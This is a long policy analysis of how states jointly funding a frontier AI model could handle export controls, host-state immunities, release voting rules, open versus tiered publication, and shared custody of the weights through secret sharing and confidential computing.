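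The November rule focuses on chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. A processor like JUPITER's has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 processors. EUROPA's trial runs used 384, about half as many.

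This restriction continues after the chips arrive. If A's data centre starts selling large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company two years after opening, the change of use requires American authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory power to impose all of these controls, for much the same reason that lawyers doubted the June order.

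The rule can also affect who receives a model. Holland & Knight reports that BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company if another customer uses it to train models for that company or supply it with models. Suppose a firm from B rents 1,000 processors on the joint cluster, trains a model and licenses it to a customer in China. The operator in A may need permission from the US government, even though neither the firm nor the cluster is American. It is unclear whether publishing the weights would have the same effect.

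The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. If the partners built their cluster in one of these countries, the United States could decide whether the cluster got its chips.

### Headquarters agreements and immunities

The partners could reduce A's power by having a treaty-based laboratory run the cluster instead of a company from A. Such a laboratory would normally sign a headquarters agreement with its host. CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France make its premises inviolable, so officials may not enter without CERN's consent. Its property is generally immune from requisition and confiscation, and national courts can't hear most cases against it.

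The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an international organisation with headquarters in England, already has a supercomputer at its main computing site in Bologna under such an agreement with Italy. A, B and C could copy this legal form.

These immunities would stop A from searching the joint model's laboratory for the weights or requisitioning its servers, and would block most lawsuits against the laboratory. They would probably also stop A from enforcing an export order against the laboratory itself. A could still send the order to the laboratory's contractors, or to its own citizens on the staff, so the treaty should explicitly exempt the weights from A's export law. Under ITER's treaty, by contrast, members' export laws take precedence.

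Immunity from seizure also doesn't exempt a project from local rules. The ITER Organization has immunities in France, but it must follow French law on nuclear safety, licensing and the environment. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to clear the next stage of the reactor's assembly until it had better answers on matters such as radiation protection. The regulator had sound reasons to act. But under a similar requirement to follow local law, A could pass a law on the safety of advanced AI and use it to suspend the joint model.

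Selling access to the model might weaken the laboratory's protection from lawsuits. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the general American statute gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which doesn't cover commercial activity. Unless a treaty grants more, a customer or a songwriter might be able to sue a laboratory that charges companies for using its model.

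Headquarters agreements also leave the host some freedom to protect itself. Switzerland's agreements with international organisations commonly reserve the government's right to take precautions for the country's security. That is reasonable for a particle accelerator. A would want the same clause for a frontier model, but almost any dispute about such a model touches on security, so the exception could remove most of the agreement's protection. B and C should at least insist that A consult them before taking such a measure and submit it to the same emergency arbitration as a lockout.

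None of this physically stops A's police from entering. Embassies have some of the strongest legal protection there is, yet in April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice-president of Ecuador to whom Mexico had granted asylum. Mexico went to the International Court of Justice, but the man stayed in an Ecuadorian prison. If A's police raided the laboratory, they could copy the weights in about half an hour, and a judgment in favour of B and C years later would not erase the copy.

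The laboratory also cannot easily leave the host state. Moving the weather centre's supercomputer to Bologna took about five years from the choice of site to the start of operations.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a state's data on another state's territory, with protections modelled on those of a real embassy. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. Estonia keeps copies of essential records in its own space in a government data centre there, so that the Estonian state can keep functioning after an invasion or a large cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the space without Estonia's permission, and the agreement protects the equipment and data from search and requisition.

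This works for Estonia partly because its data embassy is a backup, so Estonia would still have the originals at home if Luxembourg broke its promise. If B and C turned the joint cluster into a data embassy in A, the originals would be in the state they wanted protection from. A's grid would still power the cluster, and A's telephone companies would still own the cables.

B and C would benefit more from a data embassy outside A. If C had no suitable data centre at home, it could place its copy in B, under C's own law. The weights would fit easily into a space like Estonia's, but the machines needed to run a national service or train a successor would not.

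Saudi Arabia wants to host data embassies on a larger scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, describes three types. In a "private hub", a foreign government has a data centre for its own use under an agreement with Saudi Arabia, much as Estonia does in Luxembourg. In an "extended hub", a company runs the data centre, and the foreign state's law applies there. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi provider stores customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved, and that state's courts can issue orders about the data.

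An agreement between states would protect B and C more firmly than the virtual hub. A treaty binds Saudi Arabia towards the other state, whereas Saudi Arabia can amend a guarantee that exists only in its own statute. None of the three types of hub affects the American claim. Saudi Arabia needs a US licence to import advanced chips, so Washington can attach conditions to the machines even if a Saudi court has no authority over the data on them.

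### Sites in several states

The partners can also use more than one host. CERN has data centres on both the Swiss and French sides of its site. If A and B each had a full copy of the joint model and enough processors to run it, A could shut down its own site but not B's.

A second copy gives a second state the chance to misuse the model. Suppose each host has a 5 per cent chance of seizing or blocking the copy on its territory in any year, independently of the other. With one site, the partners face a 5 per cent risk of losing the model and the same risk that the host takes it. With two sites, the risk of losing both copies falls to 0.25 per cent, but the risk that at least one host seizes or blocks its copy rises to 9.75 per cent. The partners should prefer two sites if they fear a lockout more than misuse. Encryption might keep a host from reading a copy it seized, but not from turning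 off the machine.

The hosts may not act independently. If both sites use American chips, the United States could stop repairs at both with one order. A shared operator creates the same weakness, because the state where it is based can give it instructions about both sites.

Using several sites also makes export licensing more important, because every transfer of weights from A to B crosses a border. If A requires a licence for each transfer, it can block any update, leaving B with an older model. Before they pay, the partners should therefore obtain a general licence from A that covers all checkpoints and later versions, along with a treaty clause that forbids A from revoking it unilaterally.

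The operator should then send the copies automatically during training. A checkpoint from which B could continue the run takes less than three hours to send, so a daily transfer is feasible. If A stopped the transfers without warning, B would lose about a day's progress, worth roughly 4.3 million euros for a run that cost one billion euros over 230 days. B would still need a cluster of its own to finish the training.

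## Who should decide whether a joint model is released?

Even if A never sends in the police or issues an export order, the partners must still agree on whether anyone outside the project may have the finished model and what each funding state may do with it. The published plans for joint AI projects disagree sharply on both points. One requires a two-thirds vote of states to release a model, while others leave the decision to the American government or to a company.

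### From one server to everyone's

The most cautious option is a central service. The operator keeps the only copy of the model, and users in A, B and C query it through an API, which connects their software to the model. The operator can then watch for misuse, fix faults and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, but it can also cut off all of C if A insists.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares central access with a licensing system. Under licensing, the project would send the weights to approved companies or agencies in each member state, which would adapt the model and run their own services. This shortens delays for users and suits states that want the weights on their own territory. Belfield likens it to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that licensees don't copy the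 model or train it to do dangerous things, much as they check that nobody diverts nuclear fuel. However, an inventory check can reveal missing fuel but not a copied model, because the original file stays in place.

Giving each member a full copy of the weights goes further than a licence. C would hold the weights in its own right, on terms the project could not revoke. Open release goes further still by giving the weights to everyone, including states that paid nothing.

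The partners could also base the decision on how dangerous the model is. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes this for a European institution that would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years. The institution would begin by publishing its models. Once a model became too dangerous to publish, for example because it could help people attack computer networks or misuse biology, the institution would license the weights to qualified companies in exchange for funding. At the highest level of risk, it would keep the weights to itself, and a new product team would run the model as a service. The service might earn more than the institution needs, leaving a surplus for the members to share. Petropoulos and colleagues still prefer licensing for most closed models, so that the institution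 can concentrate on research.

The partners can first offer a model through a central service and later hand out copies or publish the weights, but they can't count on getting every copy back. This is a good reason to start with the central service if they disagree about the risk. But C then depends on A's goodwill for as long as the model is available only through that service.

### Votes in proportion to money

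Petropoulos and colleagues propose that a board of government representatives decide on major releases. Independent experts would propose how widely to share a model, and companies could advise, but only the governments could approve. The plan deliberately puts politicians on the board instead of scientists. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that AI is already political, so a board that only looked neutral would lead governments to use their influence covertly.

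Under the proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues, each state's votes would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. They leave the formula open, but C would have a veto under some formulas and not others. Suppose the treaty requires 75 per cent of the votes. If votes are proportional to investment, A and B have 80 per cent and can publish the model against C's wishes. If half the votes are allocated by investment and half are divided equally, A and B together have only 73.3 per cent, so they need C's support.

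The main weakness of this arrangement is that the voters have their own interests. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that governments with too much say over research funding might favour their own industries, and they could be tempted to do the same when voting on a release. If a company in B sells a competing model, B has a reason to vote against publishing the joint one. The experts could object but not overrule B.

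In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an international body to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He models it on Intelsat, an organisation of states that built a global network of communications satellites and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

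The plan has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The joint body hires one or more companies to develop the models, and it owns the results. Forethought divides the equity, meaning the shares in the project, as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity (per cent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The eight other founders together | 15 |
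| States in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves | 10 |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 |

In MacAskill's plan, only countries can vote, and their votes are proportional to their equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States holds alone. MacAskill accepts this because he doubts that the United States would join on weaker terms, and because it allows quick decisions. Publishing a model's weights, deploying a model and passing its intellectual property to a company are all major decisions. In the main text of the plan, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

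### Two-thirds of what?

The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's plan leaves out the founder test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it could remove the only firm limit on American power over release.

If countries buy all of the last 23 per cent and every share carries a vote, the United States has 52 per cent and needs another 14.7 points to pass a release. The other founders have 15 between them, so all nine together can just pass one. The United States and the later buyers would together have 75 per cent, enough to publish the weights even if every other founder and every state in good standing objected.

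Companies may buy some or all of the remaining 23 per cent of the equity but get no votes. The draft doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If they don't, the American share of the vote rises. The percentages in the next table are calculated from the equity shares and do not appear in the plan.

| Shares that count as votes | Total | American share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
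| All shares, with countries buying the last 23 | 100 | 52 per cent |
| No votes for the last 23, because companies bought them | 77 | 67.5 per cent |
| The same, and no votes for states in good standing that have not joined | 67 | 77.6 per cent |

In the second and third cases, the United States passes the vote test without any ally's support. The third case is quite plausible because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a state can be in good standing without being a member.

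The project sells the last 23 per cent in stages. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would also have 67.5 per cent on the opening day, before companies had bought anything. Its share would fall below two-thirds once countries had bought more than one of those 23 percentage points. A treaty should not let control of the weights depend on so small a sale.

The draft also treats amending the treaty as a major decision, so a state that could pass the vote test alone could change the rules on release as well as win a vote on one model.

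The founder test in the main text would prevent most of this. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders, no matter who had bought the remaining shares. Any four of those eight could stop a release, though they would own only 7.5 per cent of the project if the eight have equal shares. The test restrains American action but can't force the United States to agree to anything, because its 52 per cent of the equity lets it block every major decision in all these versions.

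### Leaving the decision to Washington or to a company

Belfield expects the United States to insist on more than a veto. He describes a partnership between the American government, its allies and AI companies. He considers three ways for the states to decide together: by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted partly by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. All three could end in deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore thinks the American government would more likely make the decision itself and notify or consult the others.

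The allies would still have what Belfield calls "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, object to decisions later, and leave. He argues that this would force the United States to act in ways that most partners could accept, since it needs their money and technology. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is important to the supply chain for advanced chips.

An ally can withhold money and machines before training, but if it leaves once the weights exist on American soil, it may get nothing. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. The project he proposes would give allies somewhat more leverage, because it would train a new model every one or two years and need money each time. A state that felt cheated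 over one model could refuse to fund the next, though this would give it leverage only if the United States still needed its contribution.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a joint laboratory unnecessary. He would let ordinary companies build AGI and encourage people, funds and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. Each company would choose its products, customers and conditions of use. The host government could block a product it considered unsafe, but would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

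Bostrom's main reason is that property rights and company law already exist and have proved durable, whereas states would need years to negotiate an untested treaty body. Private investors could also supply money that governments may not have, and rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to resist a seizure. He adds that if the United States nationalised AGI development, it would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people from ownership.

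Bostrom is doubtful about the rival designs. A laboratory modelled on CERN would employ people from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, which would make spying hard to prevent. It also might not keep up with private companies. An Intelsat for AGI would need large sums from governments. Neither would stop competitors unless states also agreed to ban them. But he concedes that an official project might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and that other states would prefer a project that did not pay most of its taxes to the United States.

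Shareholders do not necessarily have much say in what the company releases. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and would reserve those with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. He gives these numbers only as an illustration and would like the votes to be widely spread. But if 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. If C bought a fifth of the company in one-vote shares, it would have 1.8 per cent.

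Even a large share of the votes would not guarantee that C could use the model. Bostrom thinks the host government might restrict foreign sales for security reasons. If it did, C would earn dividends from a model that its hospitals could not use. A state that owned a fifth of Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 at the same time as every other customer.

### An agreement to decide later

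The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues has no voting rule. The founding states would choose between licensing the models, running them centrally and giving members access, publishing them, or some combination. The blueprint assumes licensing as an illustration and suggests that each member's access could depend on what it contributes in money, computing power, data or staff. It leaves the rest open to avoid pre-empting the founders' choices.

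The blueprint argues that joint ownership would spread technology more widely, because a single state can easily keep a model to itself, while members with different interests would find it harder to withhold one from everybody. That depends on the decision rule the founders choose. If release requires unanimity, every additional member can veto it, and withholding becomes easier. The blueprint also promises domestic companies guaranteed and cheap access to the models, but without a decision rule nobody can say who would enforce that promise.

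| Plan | Who owns the model | Who decides on release | What a small partner can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The joint body | States with two-thirds of the votes, plus six of nine founders in the main text | Votes and profits in proportion to its shares |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Apparently the institution, which may trade partial rights for private funding | A board of governments, by weighted supermajority | Votes, and access to the more sensitive models if it is a full member |
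| Abecassis and colleagues | Left to negotiation | The founding states, by a rule they have yet to choose | Probably a licence that reflects its contribution |
| Belfield | Not specified | The American government, after notifying or consulting allies | The right to object and to leave |
| Bostrom | A company | The company, unless the host government objects | Dividends, and votes that depend on the class of share |

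None of these plans promises every funding state a readable copy of the weights.

### What happens if the vote fails

What happens when a vote falls short of the required majority matters more than the size of that majority, though negotiators tend to argue about the size. Suppose A, B and C have votes in their project in proportion to their funding, so that A has 50, B has 30 and C has 20, and every decision needs two-thirds of the votes.

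Under one possible treaty, no partner may run the model until two-thirds of the votes approve. A can keep B and C from running it by doing nothing, because B and C together hold only 50 per cent of the votes. Under another treaty with the same votes, each partner may run the model from the day training ends, unless two-thirds vote to suspend that partner's access. A can then no longer act alone, and needs B's help to shut out C or C's help to shut out B.

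Raising the required majority to 90 per cent also has opposite effects under the two treaties. Under the first, any one state can keep the model from all the others. Under the second, no state can lose its access unless all three agree, including that state. Before bargaining over percentages, C should therefore find out what happens if a vote fails.

A joint model should stay unpublished by default, but the partners should have access to it by default. If they wrongly keep a model secret, they lose some benefits and can vote again next month, whereas no later vote can undo the publication of a dangerous model. Requiring consent before publication therefore protects against misuse, but requiring it before partners can use the model themselves protects whoever already controls the cluster.

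Forethought's plan requires the same supermajority to deploy a model as to release its weights. This rule is meant to stop the United States from acting alone, but it also lets the United States block either decision when every other member supports it. Members may share in the profits, influence decisions and buy advanced chips. They can also pay for API access to models that the project has chosen to open up, as can non-members in good standing. But a member has no right to run the newest model while the others disagree about deploying it.

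The plan by Petropoulos and colleagues is closer to giving members access unless it is refused. Full members can use the more sensitive models, while partial members get only lower-risk research and cloud-based products. If a state breaks the rules, for instance by passing on technology without permission, the other members can restrict its access or, in extreme cases, expel it. The plan does not specify whether access means a copy of the model or only a login.

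Bostrom would let the company sell or publish what it likes until the host government stops it. This safeguard is weak if the government acts slowly, and he recognises that AI may advance faster than officials can write rules. He proposes bringing the company and the government closer together, perhaps by placing government representatives inside the company.

Granting access unless it is refused also has a weakness. If C starts using the model for cyberattacks, it can continue until the others have organised a vote. The treaty could let any one partner suspend another's access for, say, 14 days, after which access would return automatically unless two-thirds voted to extend the suspension. This would allow a quick response without letting A lock another partner out permanently, though the treaty would also have to stop A from imposing a new suspension every two weeks.

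C would also need a physical means of exercising its right, such as its own copy of the model or a share of the key to an encrypted copy. Otherwise the operator could break the rule by closing C's account.

### The case for publishing

Open release would remove C's fear of a lockout, because C could run, inspect and adapt the model on its own machines without asking anyone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* accepts these advantages, although it argues for limits on openness. It notes that start-ups, researchers and public bodies can do a lot with the published weights of models that companies would otherwise sell only as a service. Outside scientists can also test such a model directly for faults that its developer missed.

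The economic case rests mostly on evidence about ordinary software. The Centre cites a European Commission study which found that EU companies invested about 1 billion euros in open-source software in 2018 and estimated the resulting economic impact at 65 to 95 billion euros. Model weights may not bring a similar return, because a large model needs expensive processors for as long as people use it, whereas software costs little to run once written. Small firms may also lack the engineers to run a large model.

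There is also a political argument for open release. The Centre observes that Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, while the strongest American models stay closed. A state that avoids American services by adopting a Chinese model exchanges one dependency for another. A good open model from a group of states would give it another choice. A, B and C could also benefit if foreign companies built their products around the model.

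If the funders decide before training that they will publish the model, as the European Commission did with EUROPA, governance is also simpler because nobody has to vote on whether to release the finished model.

### The case for release by level of risk

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is still that nobody can recall them or protect their safeguards afterwards. According to the Centre for Future Generations, thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed are freely available on Hugging Face. Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the damage. The developer also cannot see what most users do with published weights.

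Özcan and colleagues would therefore decide how open a model should be based on evidence of its safety. Most models could still be public. For riskier ones, the developer would check who researchers are and why they want the model before letting them download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to health data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model but can't download its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too dangerous to publish at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without them.

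A developer can also offer different levels of access without publishing any weights, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. A joint project could do the same for its services and decide separately who receives the weights.

Supporters of openness can reply that keeping a model's weights secret achieves little when similar weights are already public. The Centre cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make biological or similar weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of a model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. If the two models were comparable, keeping Opus 4 closed gave people only brief protection,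 though the tests did not measure that risk.

The strength of this reply depends on whether other developers keep releasing open models. Abecassis and colleagues expect that as open models become more dangerous, security agencies in the leading AI states will press companies to stop releasing them. If that happens, a joint open model might be the most capable model anyone could download. It would then help C's start-ups far more than it would today, but it could also do far more harm. Both effects will be small if other developers keep releasing open models.

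The partners could agree to publish each joint model once somebody else had published the weights of a similarly capable model. C would get a firm commitment to release without having to win another vote, and the release would add little new danger. The partners would need good tests to judge whether two models are similar, especially in dangerous skills, and the joint model might stay closed for years if others stopped publishing.

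Someone also has to assign the tiers. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to publish, so whoever judges the risk has much of the power over release. An operator that wanted to sell exclusive access could describe its model as dangerous. Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds, and suggest using safety cases, a method that Britain's institute uses. In a safety case, the developer makes a precise claim, such as that the model can't help a beginner produce a pathogen, and supports it with evidence and argument. In the joint project, an institute from B or C should check the operator's case, using criteria that the partners agreed before training.

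A promise of openness from the start seems sensible for a model well behind the best, like those that shared European machines have produced so far. The case for tiers is stronger for a frontier model, because a wrong decision to publish can't be reversed. But much of the published argument for tiers comes from one think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, and it deals mainly with risks to the public, so it is less useful to a small partner. Under the think tank's three stages, fewer people receive the weights as the models improve, until C can use the model it paid for only through someone else's server. C should therefore insist that the risk level limits only what outsiders get, and that its own access ends only if the other partners vote to suspend it.

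## Can custody be split so that no partner can act alone?

A treaty can give C a vote and a right of access, but an operator with the only readable copy of the weights can ignore both. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project therefore adds a technical safeguard, meant to stop the United States from taking full control once AGI exists. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and give parts to each of the nine founding states, and nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of them agreed. A footnote in *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, suggests "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method", but the plan gives no other engineering advice.

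Shamir's method is more than 40 years old and works well for locking a stored file. But it doesn't protect a model while the model is running, which is the only time the model is useful.

### Sharing a secret among three states

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published his threshold scheme in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. Suppose A, B and C want to protect the secret number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. A trusted dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The dealer calculates modulo 11, so numbers start again at 0 after 10, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Each state gets one point on the line.

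| State | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. If B and C combine their shares, they see that the line rises from 2 to 5 in one step, so its slope is 3. Going back two steps from B's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A and B get the same answer from 10 and 2, and so do A and C from 10 and 5.

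On its own, A knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on for all 11 possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, A's share doesn't make any secret more likely than the others. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share doesn't contain the missing information.

If any six of the nine founders had to cooperate, the dealer would use a curve with five random coefficients instead of a line. Six points determine such a curve, but five reveal nothing about the secret. To protect a real key, the dealer would also replace 11 with a prime number of about 78 digits.

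The partners can give some states more shares than others. If A gets five shares, B three and C two, and opening the file takes seven, then A can open it with either partner, but B and C can't open it without A. If each state gets one share and opening the file takes two, B and C can open it without A. C should therefore ask for equal shares even if it accepts votes in proportion to each state's funding.

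Under Forethought's lock, each founder counts equally, although votes in the project depend on equity. Six of the eight other founders could therefore decrypt the weights without the United States, even though the treaty would let the United States block the decision to release them. American negotiators would probably object.

Shares can also leak over time. A spy might steal A's share in January and B's in June. The partners can prevent the spy from combining them by regularly adding the points of a new random line through zero to their shares. If that line is 4x, the shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6, which still encode the secret, 7. Combining A's old share with B's new one would give the spy 10, which is wrong. If C leaves the project, A and B can refresh their shares without C. C's old share then becomes useless, as long as A and B delete their old ones.

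### Why the partners would share a key

A share in Shamir's scheme is as long as the secret. If the partners split the weights this way, each state would store two terabytes of meaningless numbers, and two states would have to combine four terabytes to recover the model. It is much easier to encrypt the weights with a 32-byte key and split only the key. The encrypted file can then be stored on almost any server, because it is useless without the key.

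The joint project would produce many files, including daily checkpoints. The operator could encrypt each file with a separate key and then encrypt those keys with one master key, a method called envelope encryption. The partners would split only the master key among themselves, so they wouldn't need new shares for every checkpoint.

Simple secret sharing protects the key only until the partners first use it, because whoever combines the shares sees the whole key and can copy it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) explains how more advanced threshold schemes avoid this. Each party performs part of the decryption with its own share, so nobody ever assembles the whole key.

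Companies that store cryptocurrency already use threshold schemes to sign payments. NIST, the American standards agency, is collecting designs of such schemes for signing, decryption and other tasks. Research teams had presented 60 previews by October 2026, but NIST had not yet confirmed a deadline for full submissions, so a standard will not be ready soon.

### Opening the model inside protected hardware

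To run the model, a processor multiplies numbers by the weights, so it normally needs their actual values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats full decryption as a requirement. If two states unlocked the file on an ordinary machine in A, A's engineers could copy the readable weights from the machine's memory.

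A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this by hiding a running program's memory, even from the machine's administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a program inside one can get its key from a single key service. With a separate key server in each state, A, B and C could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. The operator starts a small program called a loader in the protected environment.
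2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loader and signs it, together with a new public key that the loader has just created. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The key servers in A, B and C each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the version of the loader that their governments have approved.
4. Each server that accepts the loader encrypts its share with the loader's public key and sends it. Only the loader can read the shares.
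5. Once it has two shares, the loader reconstructs the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a commercial design that works in much the same way, with one key-release service.

Software for the quorum exists too. The *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) separates the people who operate protected machines from the consortium members who control them. Members vote on proposals under written rules that the system records in an encrypted ledger, according to Microsoft's *Overview of Confidential Consortium Framework*. Microsoft already uses the framework in a commercial service for tamper-resistant records. A, B and C could use it to approve loaders and release keys, while the model ran elsewhere.

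### What the quorum has to check

The key servers would protect B and C only if the approved loader doesn't leak the weights. If A's engineers wrote it alone, they could add a function that sends the weights to a server they control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to inspect the source code. The loader needn't contain any secrets. A well-designed one can also run many different models, so the partners wouldn't have to review a new program for every checkpoint.

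They would also have to check that the program on the machine matches the code they read. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same code gets exactly the same file. B and C can compile the loader themselves and compare the result with A's version. If the files differ, they refuse to release their shares.

The partners must also decide how long their approval lasts. If the loader can keep the key indefinitely, B and C have no control after the first day. The partners could instead program it to erase the key and the readable weights every 24 hours unless two states renew their approval. But then A could shut C out by persuading B not to renew. A longer approval period would give C more reliable access but let any misuse of the model continue for longer.

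B and C might want to test the model before they approve it, without showing A their test questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Britain's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, put a model and a set of biology questions into one protected environment. The institute couldn't see the weights, and Anthropic couldn't see the questions. The evaluation took less than two hours. However, the trial involved no real secrets, because the questions and the model (GPT-2, a small model from 2019) were already public.

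### What protected hardware costs

Confidential computing now slows models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4 to 8 per cent loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent on the newer B200 chips with well-configured software, and about 1.5 per cent for a model with 229 billion parameters running on four chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared the protected and unprotected modes on the same machine.

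Poor configuration raised the loss to between 30 and 40 per cent. Nearly all the slowdown comes from encrypting communication with and between the chips, and the calculations themselves are hardly slower. Each instruction the main processor sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. One test program sent 181 separate instructions per step, and each step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into one, each step took only 1.04 times as long.

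The two-terabyte joint model would not fit on Asad and Grunseid's test machine, whose eight B200s each have 183 gigabytes of usable memory, or about 1.46 terabytes in total. The operator could compress each parameter to one byte, perhaps with some loss of quality, or spread the model over two machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they consider harder to protect efficiently.

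A busy service may also need more spare capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the larger of two models tested can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode.

### Where the protection stops

Physical access to the hardware weakens this protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial, though narrowing, gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with such access. This gap is especially important here because A, the state that B and C are trying to restrain, controls the site.

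NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other threats that the technology doesn't cover, such as vulnerable inference software and a compromised administrator of the key-release system. Protected hardware also doesn't guarantee access, because the operator can still turn the machine off, block its network connection or refuse to start the loader. Three key servers don't help B and C if the only encrypted copy is on a machine in A that isn't running.

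The partners must also trust the companies that make the hardware. *Security Model*, from the Canadian developer Cohere, lists what customers of its protected model service must trust, including Intel or AMD processors, NVIDIA chips and Intel's attestation service. All three hardware companies are American. If A, B and C are not, this arrangement makes the partners less dependent on A but more dependent on American suppliers. If the partners also used an American company's attestation service, a US order to shut it down could prevent the loader from getting its key.

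An open system could reduce this dependence a little. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype on Intel and NVIDIA hardware that lets users check the attestation through independent parties, so they needn't rely on a single provider for everything, although the chips still come from the same manufacturers.

### The weights exist before anyone encrypts them

Even a perfect lock on the finished model would not stop the operator from acting alone if it had already copied the weights. The operator can normally read the weights and checkpoints on its machines throughout training. A could let B and C lock the final file while keeping an earlier copy itself.

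Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to deal with this. The operator can train the model on tightly secured machines and then destroy every readable copy. Inspectors from B and C could watch the operator wipe the disks, but they couldn't prove that no other copy exists. The other way is to run all of the training in protected hardware and generate the loader's master key there too.

Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13 per cent loss of speed when they trained models on eight protected chips in one machine. If a full cluster slowed by the same share, the 230-day run would take about a month longer. That estimate is unreliable for a cluster of hundreds of chips, because the test didn't include traffic between machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists secure architectures for pre-training, the main stage of training, as something for researchers to design.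 It also lists fine-tuning in protected hardware, which B would need to adapt the model for its hospitals.

The partners can therefore lock a finished model with existing technology, but for now they would have to trust the operator or watch it very closely during training.

### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption could, in principle, let a computer run the model without ever decrypting it, so the partners wouldn't need protected hardware. The operator calculates with encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted answer, which only the holder of the key can read. If the key were split among A, B and C, A couldn't read any answer without another state's help.

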